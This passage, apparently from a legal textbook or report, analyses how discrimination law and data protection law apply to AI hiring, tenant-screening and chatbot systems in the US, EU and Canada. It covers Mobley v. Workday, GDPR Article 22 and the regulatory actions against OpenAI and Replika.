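In a claim of intentional discrimination, the claimant must show that the defendant treated her worse because of a protected characteristic. A clear American example involving hiring software is the settlement with iTutorGroup, which recruited people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant submitted the same application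 with two different birth dates and got an interview only with the later one. In August 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 to more than 200 rejected applicants, or less than $1,900 each on average, without admitting wrongdoing.

Trained models rarely contain a rule like that. A model that learns from past hires can disadvantage older people through their graduation years, or women through career breaks, without anyone intending it. Most AI cases therefore rely on disparate impact, where the defendant's motives do not matter.

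### Proving disparate impact

American courts developed the proof of disparate impact in employment cases, starting with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required diplomas and test scores that excluded many Black workers and had no proven connection to job performance. A claimant must first prove that a specific practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer can then justify the practice as job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it equally well.

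Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply for sales jobs, and a screening tool passes 180 of the men (30%) and 80 of the women (20%) to recruiters. Federal guidelines from 1978 contain a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate is 67% of the men's, so the tool fails. It would have had to pass at least 96 women to meet the rule.

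Courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap, and many look for a difference of about two standard deviations. In this example it is about 3.5. With a tenth of the applicants (18 of 60 men and 8 of 40 women), the ratio would still be 67%, but the difference would shrink to 1.1 standard deviations and the claim would probably fail. When a tool screens very large numbers of people, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If it screened 600,000 men and 400,000 women and passed 30% and 29% of them, chance could not explain the gap, yet the tool would easily satisfy the four-fifths rule. The parties would argue about whether one percentage point matters.

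The employer in the first example might reply that the tool predicts sales, and cite a study showing that people with high scores sell more. The women could answer that the tool gives higher scores for unbroken employment, and that a version without this factor predicts sales just as well and passes 25% of women. Such alternatives are easier to find for software than for a written exam, because an engineer can retrain a model many times and compare the results. But a claimant needs access to the model and its training data to find one.

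Claims under the federal Age Discrimination in Employment Act are harder to win, because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a better alternative existed. Remedies are limited too. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race and sex at work, a claimant who proves disparate impact can recover lost pay and get an order changing the practice, but must prove intent to get punitive damages or damages for distress.

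### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Nearly four years after it began, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the recruitment platform of Workday, a personnel software company, and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His CV shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black college. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its AI recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability.

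Federal employment discrimination statutes apply to employers, employment agencies and "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the plaintiff Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination against Workday in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She also ruled that he had not adequately alleged that Workday was an employment agency, because he did not allege that it finds workers for employers. But she held that Workday could be an agent, because he plausibly alleged that employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting candidates or moving them on to interviews.

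One of Lin's reasons was that Workday's position would leave a gap in liability. She asked its lawyers about a vendor that secretly sets its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who did not know about the setting would not be liable for intentional discrimination, and if the statutes did not cover vendors, nobody would be. Lin also found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes software from a human recruiter doing the same task.

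One serious objection to treating a software vendor as an agent is that agents normally act under the control of the person they work for, and an employer cannot inspect Workday's scoring, let alone direct it. Chang (2026), arguing for vendor liability in *Algorithm as Agent*, replies that a right of control is enough, and that employers have one because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. But customers of almost any online software can do those things, so this reasoning would make almost any online software vendor an agent.

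Chang's other test, based on how much weight the software's output carries in the decision, is more useful. A database that only stores applications carries none. Lin similarly said that the vendor of a spreadsheet program would not be liable if an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty. The disputed cases in between involve tools whose rankings recruiters may ignore but seldom do, and Chang would treat their vendors as agents. Chang answers the complaint that this would cripple the software industry by arguing that staffing agencies have lived with the same liability for decades and that contracts can shift the cost to employers.

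In May 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* allowed Mobley to notify applicants aged 40 and over across the country of his collective action. This resembles a class action, except that each person has to opt in. Lin reasoned that the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, however much weight each employer gave its recommendations. More than 15,000 people joined, though Workday had speculated that the group might number "hundreds of millions".

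The plaintiffs won most of the rulings in 2026. In March Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age statute. Two federal appeals courts have ruled the other way, as HR Dive notes, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. In June Lin allowed claims under California's statute, which the plaintiffs could fall back on, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal early. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under California law, and that the plaintiffs allege Workday does the screening from its California headquarters. Applicants who live and apply for work in other states may therefore be able to use California law.

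The plaintiffs have done less well on evidence. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. The ruling gives every vendor a reason to run such tests through its lawyers. On September 14 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would include everyone affected unless they opted out. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data do not include it. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and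 the nearly 500 that had not.

If the data really contain no ages, the plaintiffs cannot yet calculate the selection rates that the proof begins with. The comparison between employers also weakens their case by suggesting that rejection alone reveals little about the software. It does not show that the software is fair, because most applicants are rejected everywhere, and an unfair tool could do real damage that a list of rejections would not reveal. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

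Even if the plaintiffs won completely, each person might receive little money. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the plaintiffs, relying on a Workday witness, put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications submitted through its recruiting software and more than 27 million job offers, or about thirteen applications for each offer. Most rejected applicants would have been rejected under a fair system too, and a court would have to allow for that when awarding lost pay. An order to test or change a tool that thousands of employers use would be more valuable.

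### SafeRent

In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis, a Black tenant in Massachusetts, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent after a landlord rejected her because of a low SafeRent score. Louis had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers much of the rent. She and others alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in July 2023 a federal judge let the claims under the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination, go forward.

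SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. The company paid about $2.3 million, of which $1.175 million went to a fund for the tenants and most of the rest to their lawyers. It also agreed that, for five years, it would supply scores on applicants with housing vouchers only if independent experts had validated the scoring. For a developer, that term probably mattered more than the money, because it also covered scores supplied to landlords who weren't part of the case.

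### The federal retreat

The EEOC backed Mobley in a brief in April 2024, but in January 2025 it withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to deprioritise enforcing disparate impact rules. In September the EEOC told staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact, and in December the Justice Department rescinded its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal funds.

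None of this changed the statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and a president cannot repeal it. An applicant whose complaint the EEOC closes can still sue. But the EEOC can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, and a rejected applicant cannot, so the retreat removes that help from the people who most need it. Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, a law firm's note for employers, predicted few or no new federal cases of this kind but more private suits and state claims.

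States have moved in that direction. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, after the attorney general alleged that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. California's regulations of October 2025 define an employer's agent to include someone who uses an automated system to do work traditionally done by the employer, which closely follows Lin's reasoning. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that Illinois has banned the use of AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026. In October 2026 Connecticut barred employers from using reliance on an automated tool as a defence. Its human rights commission may also consider anti-bias testing, which gives firms some reason to disclose their tests instead of keeping them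 privileged.

New York City's experience suggests that a rule achieves little without effective enforcement. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies.

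### The European Union

Several EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral criterion puts people of a particular group at a particular disadvantage and is not an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. They contain no four-fifths rule. Coverage varies by characteristic, with race protected in work, housing and services, but age and disability only in work unless national law goes further.

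The main advantage of EU law over American law is its burden of proof. A claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU Court of Justice applied this approach to a pay system that workers could not understand. Once they showed that women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system was fair. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to know who got the job or why, but that a judge can count the employer's silence against it. Neither case involved AI, but they suggest how a European judge could treat a vendor that refuses to explain a score.

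Most of the European decisions on algorithms come from equality bodies, the public institutions that handle discrimination complaints. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied the shifted burden of proof in a complaint by Robin Pocornie, a Black student whose university used exam-monitoring software. She said the software failed to detect her face unless she shone a lamp on it. In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence to presume race discrimination, so the university had to produce evidence to rebut the presumption. It did so, and in October 2023 the institute concluded that the software had not discriminated against her, though the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint.

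In February 2025, however, the same institute found that Meta had discriminated indirectly on the basis of sex in how Facebook distributed job ads. The campaign group Global Witness had placed ads on Facebook without choosing an audience by sex, then used the figures that Meta gives advertisers to see who had received them. Facebook showed ads for mechanics' jobs mostly to men and ads for preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. France's Defender of Rights, the national equality body, reached a similar conclusion about Facebook job ads later that year.

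Neither institution could force Meta to change anything, because the Dutch institute's findings do not bind the parties and the French body can recommend and publicise but cannot fine. A complainant who wants compensation or an enforceable order has to go to court, where such a finding is useful evidence. Some other countries give their equality bodies more power. In 2018 Finland's equality tribunal considered the case of a man who was refused credit online by a lender that had not looked at his own finances. The lender had scored him on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, and would have given him the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal banned the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of €100,000, but it had no power to award him compensation.

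### Canada

Canadian human rights law does not require proof of intent (Dobson, 2026, *Even if discrimination isn't intentional, employers can still be on the hook*, Canadian HR Reporter). A claimant must show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered a disadvantage, and that the characteristic was a factor in it. The respondent must then justify its rule and show that it could not have accommodated her without undue hardship. She normally has a year to file.

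In Ontario and British Columbia, a claimant applies directly to a human rights tribunal. Complaints about federally regulated employers, such as banks and airlines, go first to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which decides whether to send them to a tribunal. Filing is free, and a claimant can appear without a lawyer. The federal statute caps compensation for pain and suffering at C$20,000, with up to C$20,000 more if the discrimination was wilful or reckless. Ontario and British Columbia have no cap, and awards for injury to dignity there commonly fall between C$10,000 and C$35,000, plus any lost wages. Tribunals can also order a respondent to change its practices. No Canadian human rights tribunal appears to have decided yet whether an AI system discriminated.

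Claimants in the common-law provinces cannot go straight to court instead, because of *Seneca College v. Bhadauria* (1981). Pushpa Bhadauria, who had a doctorate in mathematics and was of South Asian origin, applied for ten teaching posts at an Ontario college and never got an interview. Ontario's Court of Appeal recognised a new tort of discrimination so that she could sue. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision, holding that the province's human rights code already provided a complete system for such complaints. Ontario has since allowed its courts to award compensation for discrimination, but only in a lawsuit that also rests on another legal wrong.

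The ruling matters more in AI cases than it did in Bhadauria's. She had one college to complain about and a loss that a tribunal could assess. A biased screening tool might deprive thousands of people of a small chance of a job, and in Canada outside Quebec, a plaintiff like Mobley would have trouble starting a class action based on discrimination alone.

Quebec has a civil-law system, and its Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms lets victims sue for damages. In December 2022 its Court of Appeal authorised a class action against Facebook in *Beaulieu v. Facebook*. The plaintiff alleges that the company let advertisers exclude people from job and housing ads by age, sex or race, and that its own systems did the same. Authorisation allows the case to proceed but does not decide whether Facebook discriminated.

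### Patterns nobody sees, and errors everybody shares

People excluded from an advertisement never learn that it existed. People rejected by a screening tool know the outcome but cannot compare it with anyone else's. In the cases above, the pattern became visible when someone could run the system twice or observe its results for many people. The iTutorGroup applicant applied again with one date changed, and Global Witness bought its own ads. Applicants cannot easily repeat either experiment on a hiring platform that does not disclose its scores. Public audits help only with the groups they cover, and New York City's rules require figures for sex, race and ethnicity but not age. Partly for this reason, some plaintiffs have turned to other laws. Chang describes a suit filed in January 2026 against Eightfold, another hiring software company. The suit relies on consumer reporting law, which gives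 people rights to see and correct their files.

A harmful system may also affect all groups equally. If duplicate arrest entries like those that made Rosa lose her flat occur at the same rate in every group, she has no discrimination claim, however bad the database is. If Black applicants have more arrests on file and so more duplicates, Rosa may have a claim if she is Black, but a white applicant with the same triple entry might not.

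The law also measures the gap between groups, not the quality of the decisions. In the sales example, the employer could remove the gap by passing only 20% of the men. Sixty fewer men would reach a recruiter, no woman would be better off, and the tool would satisfy the four-fifths rule. A more responsible developer would look for a better model, but disparate impact law gives it a reason to do so only where the errors fall unequally on groups that the statutes protect. A faulty model may reject someone for an unusual job title or file format, which are not protected characteristics, and that person may be rejected by every employer that uses the software.

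## Data protection law

Data protection law protects people whatever group they belong to. In the EU, if a hiring tool rejects a man because of his unusual job title, he can find out what data the employer holds about him, require it to correct mistakes, and often insist that a person review the decision.

The main statute is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, any information that relates to an identifiable living person. This includes predictions, so Rosa's score of 41 is personal data, like her arrest record. Most duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The screening company is the controller of its files and scores, and the landlord is also a controller when he uses the report to choose a tenant. Firms outside the EU must comply if they offer goods or services to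 people inside it, so European regulators can reach American and Chinese developers.

### From personal data to AI harms

A controller needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six, including consent, the performance of a contract and the controller's legitimate interests. Developers that train models on text copied from the web usually rely on legitimate interests, because they cannot ask millions of strangers for consent. They must show that the interest is genuine, that they need the data to pursue it, and that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. An appeal court in Cologne accepted this argument in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training its models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

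Controllers must also keep personal data accurate, which matters when a chatbot invents facts about a real person. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to his country's regulator in 2025 that ChatGPT had said he murdered two of his sons. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, but he says the crime never happened. The duty of accuracy applies even if nobody else saw the answer, whereas a defamation claimant normally has to show that somebody else received the false statement.

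The rights of access, correction and deletion would help Rosa most. In the EU she could ask the landlord for her data free of charge and normally get it within a month, along with any information he has about its source. That would give her the name of the screening company, which few renters know. She could then ask the company for its file, find the triple entry and demand a correction. These rights work well for a database, where an employee can delete a row, but badly for a trained model, as the Canadian regulators found when they investigated ChatGPT.

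### Automated decisions under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a flat, a job or a loan will usually have such effects. A firm may still automate the decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a statute authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human review, give their side and contest the result.

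Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms an incentive to put an employee between the software and the applicant. Judges look at what the employee does. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud, and it found that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic.

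A harder problem arises when one firm calculates the score and another makes the decision. A bank refused a loan to a German woman after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain it. The agency outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise the agency would fall outside Article 22 and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen, which would leave a gap in protection. Judge Lin made a very similar argument about vendors in the Workday case.

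If Rosa's landlord simply follows the screening company's "decline" result, the company has itself made a decision about her and must meet the conditions of Article 22. If he reads her references and often overrules the score, the company probably has not made such a decision. Whether Article 22 applies to the company therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of which of her data the credit agency had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

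For Rosa, such an explanation might read, with invented figures, "With one arrest on file instead of three, your score would have been 58, and we recommend acceptance from 50." She would see both the error and its effect. If the company claimed a trade secret, it would have to give the information to the regulator or judge, who would weigh the secret against her right. That right removes part of the "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues describe, because she can ask for the explanation before she has any theory about what went wrong. However, she is only certain to get it if the decision falls under Article 22, and she may be owed much less if the landlord made his own judgment.

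### Compensation under Article 82

Under Article 82, anyone who suffers damage because of a GDPR breach can sue for compensation without going to a regulator first. The claimant must prove the breach, the damage and the causal link. The controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

Purely financial loss counts, so Rosa could in principle recover her extra rent and fees. She would still have to show that the landlord would have accepted her if the file had been accurate.

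Most disputes concern non-material damage, such as distress or loss of control over one's data. The leading case began when Austria's postal company used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings from social and demographic data. A man it linked to a party he disliked claimed €1,000 for his upset, although the company had not passed the guess to anyone. In May 2023 the Court of Justice held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. In later cases it added that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, that an apology may sometimes be enough, and that the award must compensate without punishing, so a company pays no more for a deliberate breach than for a careless one.

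National courts set the amounts, and they are usually small:

- Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 in November 2024 for a user whose phone number strangers had matched to his Facebook profile. The leak affected some 533 million people worldwide.
- Austria's Supreme Court awarded the privacy campaigner Max Schrems €500 because Facebook had answered his request for access incompletely.
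- In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 for sending his internet address to Meta in the United States. It applied the parallel rules for EU institutions.

Few people will sue on their own for €100. Since 2020, EU law has required member states to let approved organisations sue on behalf of many consumers, including over GDPR breaches. The German ruling makes such suits easier because everyone affected by a leak has lost control of their data. Distress after an automated rejection varies more from person to person, so it is harder to claim for in a group suit.

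### Four Canadian regulators and one chatbot

On May 6, 2026, Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published joint findings on ChatGPT, three years after they began investigating. They examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used at that time.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) covers seven issues: appropriate purposes, valid consent, openness about practices, accuracy, people's ability to see, correct and delete their data, how long OpenAI kept data, and its responsibility for the data it held. The regulators accepted that building ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose but objected to how OpenAI had collected its training data. More than 99% of that data came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and forums containing people's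 health conditions, political views and information about children.

OpenAI argued that people had given implied consent. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan commissioners disagreed, because much of the material was sensitive and few people would have expected a company to train a model on their old posts. They also required express consent for training on users' conversations. They found that OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history but had not assessed whether their answers about individuals were generally correct.

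The findings on deletion show how poorly existing rights fit a trained model. OpenAI told the regulators that it could not make a model unlearn one person's information. It could add the person's details to a blocklist to keep them out of answers, and filter them out of future training, but it did so only after verifying that the information related uniquely to the person asking. Someone with a common name might be told only that the name was somewhere in the training data.

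All four regulators found the complaint justified ("well-founded", in their terms), but they disagreed about whether OpenAI had since solved the problem.

| Regulator | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved | OpenAI's new measures greatly reduce the remaining risk |
| British Columbia | Unresolved | OpenAI has not obtained, and cannot obtain, the consent that the statute requires for scraped data |
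| Alberta | Unresolved | Same as British Columbia |
| Quebec | Purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; consent and retention unresolved; no finding on openness or accuracy | Its statute differs from the others on openness and accuracy |

The shorter Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec, whereas the overview includes retention.

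OpenAI rejected most of the findings but changed its practices during the investigation. It retired both models, built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data, adopted retention schedules, and began testing how accurately its newer models describe people. It also promised that by early August 2026 it would warn users who had not signed in, before their first question, that it might review their chats and train on them. By early November it promised to make data exports easier to read and to test a safeguard that makes its models refuse to name the young relatives of public figures. It must send the regulators quarterly reports until it has kept every promise.

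The federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's measures partly on the ground that the public now knows more about how companies train language models, so people's reasonable expectations have changed. This argument is questionable, because a company could benefit from it by making a practice common before a regulator rules on it. The British Columbian and Albertan commissioners said that their more specific statutes did not allow such a flexible reading. Their position is also awkward, because ChatGPT still operates in two provinces whose regulators believe that its models breach the law.

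None of the four announced a fine, and the federal commissioner could not have imposed one. Under the federal privacy statute of 2000, the commissioner can investigate, compel evidence, publish findings, recommend changes and sign compliance agreements, but cannot issue binding orders. To get an order, the commissioner or the complainant must go to the Federal Court, which considers the matter afresh and can award damages. In 2010 the court awarded C$5,000 to Mirza Nammo, whose bank had refused him a business loan because the credit agency TransUnion supplied another man's record as his. His case is probably the closest Canadian precedent for Rosa.

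The provincial regulators have more power. Those in British Columbia and Alberta can issue binding orders, and did so in 2021 against the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Since September 2023, Quebec's regulator has been able to impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has said it will consider how OpenAI follows its recommendations before deciding on further action.

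Federal reform has failed so far. Bill C-27 would have let the commissioner issue orders and recommend penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, but it lapsed when the prime minister prorogued Parliament in January 2025. The government has since promised new privacy legislation.

### Italy's fine and the one-stop shop

European regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to use this power over the launch of ChatGPT. According to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante began investigating on its own initiative after press reports about a bug that exposed some users' conversation titles to others on March 20, 2023. Ten days after the bug, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italians' data. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million after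 finding that OpenAI had not reported the breach to the Garante, had trained its models without first identifying a lawful basis, had informed people poorly, had no age checks, and had not run an information campaign the Garante had ordered in 2023.

On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision without ruling on any of those accusations. The judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), concerns only whether the Garante was the right authority to decide. The answer depends on the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, which works as follows:

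1. If a company has no establishment in the EU, meaning no stable and genuine activity there, each national authority can act against it on its own territory.
2. If it has a main or single establishment in the EU and its processing affects people in several member states, the authority of the country where that establishment is takes the lead.
3. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They can object, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which all the national authorities sit, settles any dispute that remains.
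4. Other authorities can still act alone if the matter affects only their own country, if they urgently need a provisional measure, or if the lead authority declines the case.

The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company opens its first European establishment in the middle of a case. OpenAI incorporated an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug. The Garante opened formal proceedings on January 26, 2024, and on February 15 the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment in Europe. The Garante fined OpenAI more than eight months later. Judge Damiana Colla relied on an EDPB opinion from 2019, under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made a final decision.

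The Garante had foreseen the problem. It sent Ireland the breaches it thought were continuing and kept those it thought were over before February 2024. Colla rejected the distinction because the EDPB had written that such questions arise "mainly" with continuing breaches, which does not exclude completed ones. A regulator would also have to decide whether each breach was continuing, a question about the merits, before it knew whether it had the power to consider the merits. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had already sent their files to Ireland.

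In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) criticise the judgment, arguing that Colla showed why Italy lost the case but not how Ireland could gain power over conduct that had ended before OpenAI had any establishment there. For example, OpenAI failed to report a breach within the required 72 hours, and that deadline passed a day before it incorporated its Irish company, so if Ireland cannot punish the failure, no authority can. Christakis and Monga give DeepSeek, a Chinese developer without an EU establishment, as an example of what could follow. About a dozen authorities are investigating it, and it could end all their cases at once by opening a European office.

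The worry about incentives is well-founded, because a developer that expects fines now has a reason to delay opening a European office until a regulator is close to a decision. It is less certain that no regulator could then act. The EDPB opinion provides for the case to continue before the new lead authority, which suggests that the new authority can also decide it. The Irish regulator could test this by ruling on the launch of ChatGPT. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) noted in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest civil court.

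### Replika and the claim that no fine survived

After the annulment, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarised European enforcement against generative AI in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The article limits this claim to breaches linked to the launch of ChatGPT, between November 2022 and March 2023. The claim would be wrong if applied to generative AI in general.

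In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka, an American company, €5 million over Replika, a chatbot that plays a friend, therapist or romantic partner. It found that, as of February 2, 2023, Luka had not identified lawful bases for its processing, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age checks, although Luka said the service was for adults. The Garante's press release, *AI*, also reports that the age checks Luka later introduced were still deficient.

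Luka tried the argument that later worked for OpenAI, claiming that the Dutch authority should lead because Luka had employees in the Netherlands who took part in decisions about data. The Garante rejected this in its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) because Luka did not name a Dutch company or supply any document, and its own terms described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Rome judgment therefore does not obviously threaten this fine, since OpenAI's establishment was formally recognised and Luka's was unproven. The fine stands, but Luka has appealed and the Garante lists the appeal as pending, so no court has yet upheld it.

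Regulators have often achieved more with quick orders than with fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let people opt out of training and introduced an age check. In 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's processing of Italians' data and imposed a provisional limit on Clothoff, an app that produces fake nude images of real people, according to the Garante's *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). Emergency measures are an exception to the one-stop shop, so the Rome judgment does not affect this power.

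### Ireland's inquiries and the proposed changes

Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so its Data Protection Commission leads most of the important AI cases. It too has obtained results without fines. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause training AI on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the commission asked the Irish High Court to stop X, formerly Twitter, from using Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed the next month to stop permanently.

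The Data Protection Commission's formal inquiries are slower. In September 2024 it opened an inquiry into whether Google had properly assessed the risks to people before training its PaLM 2 model. In April 2025 it announced another into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok. In February 2026 it announced a second inquiry into X, about sexualised images of real people that Grok apparently generated without their consent (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Researchers said some of the images appeared to show children, according to PBS's *Musk's Grok chatbot faces EU privacy investigation over sexualized deepfake images*. All three inquiries still appear to be open, and the commission has not published a decision on the OpenAI files it received from other countries.

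An EU regulation adopted in November 2025 is meant to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, it will generally give authorities 15 months to investigate them, or longer if they are complex.

The European Commission also wants to change the substance of the GDPR. Its "Digital Omnibus" proposal of November 2025 would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and would narrow the definition of personal data. It would relax Article 22 by letting a firm use the contract exception even where an employee could have made the decision. That would make automated refusals easier to justify, though the rights to human review and contesting the result would remain. The proposal was still under negotiation in mid-2026.

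### Fixed damages in Illinois

The United States has no general federal data protection statute. Congress has regulated particular kinds of data, such as credit reports and medical records. About twenty states have passed general privacy laws, but nearly all of them leave enforcement to public officials. (Some state attorneys general also bring claims over children's data.)

The main exception is Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans, and hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. Anyone whose rights the company violates can sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional, or for the actual loss if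 that is higher, plus legal fees.

In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a 14-year-old boy whose thumbprint an amusement park had taken for his season pass did not have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Four years later the EU's Court of Justice decided the opposite about the GDPR. A claimant in Illinois can skip the element that Europeans find hardest to prove, and a lawyer can multiply a fixed sum by the size of the class. A company that scans 10,000 people without a release faces $10 million, even if it was only careless. At the German rate of €100 each, the same number of people would receive €1 million, and only if all of them sued.

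The best-known AI case was about a Facebook feature that recognised faces in users' photographs and suggested names for them. Facebook settled for $650 million, and about 1.6 million people received roughly $400 each.

Fixed damages can also add up to absurd sums. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company commits a new violation with every scan. The restaurant chain White Castle, the defendant, had for years required employees to scan their fingerprints to see their pay slips, and it estimated that it could owe $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind, but federal judges disagreed about whether the limit applied to earlier scans.

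The act covers little besides biometric data. Rosa could claim at least $1,000 under it from a company that scanned her face without a release, but nothing from one that scored her on duplicate arrest records, even if that company was reckless.

### Harm outside the data

Some AI harms involve no personal data. Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt a false answer about the airline's refund policy, not about him, so he could not have complained that data about him were inaccurate. Instructions for making a poison involve no personal data either, nor does software that raises the rent of an entire building. A prediction about a neighbourhood becomes personal data only when somebody uses it to judge an individual who lives there.

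The GDPR does not protect the personal data of dead people, although member states may pass their own rules on it. Parents whose child has died after months of conversation with a chatbot generally cannot use the GDPR to obtain the child's chat records.

Physical injury usually falls outside this body of law as well. Naibel Benavides Leon died because a car ran a stop sign, and better protection of her personal data would not have saved her. In the chatbot cases, a regulator can punish missing age checks, as the Garante did with Replika. But to get compensation under Article 82, a family would have to prove that the missing check caused the death, which is at least as difficult as proving causation in tort.

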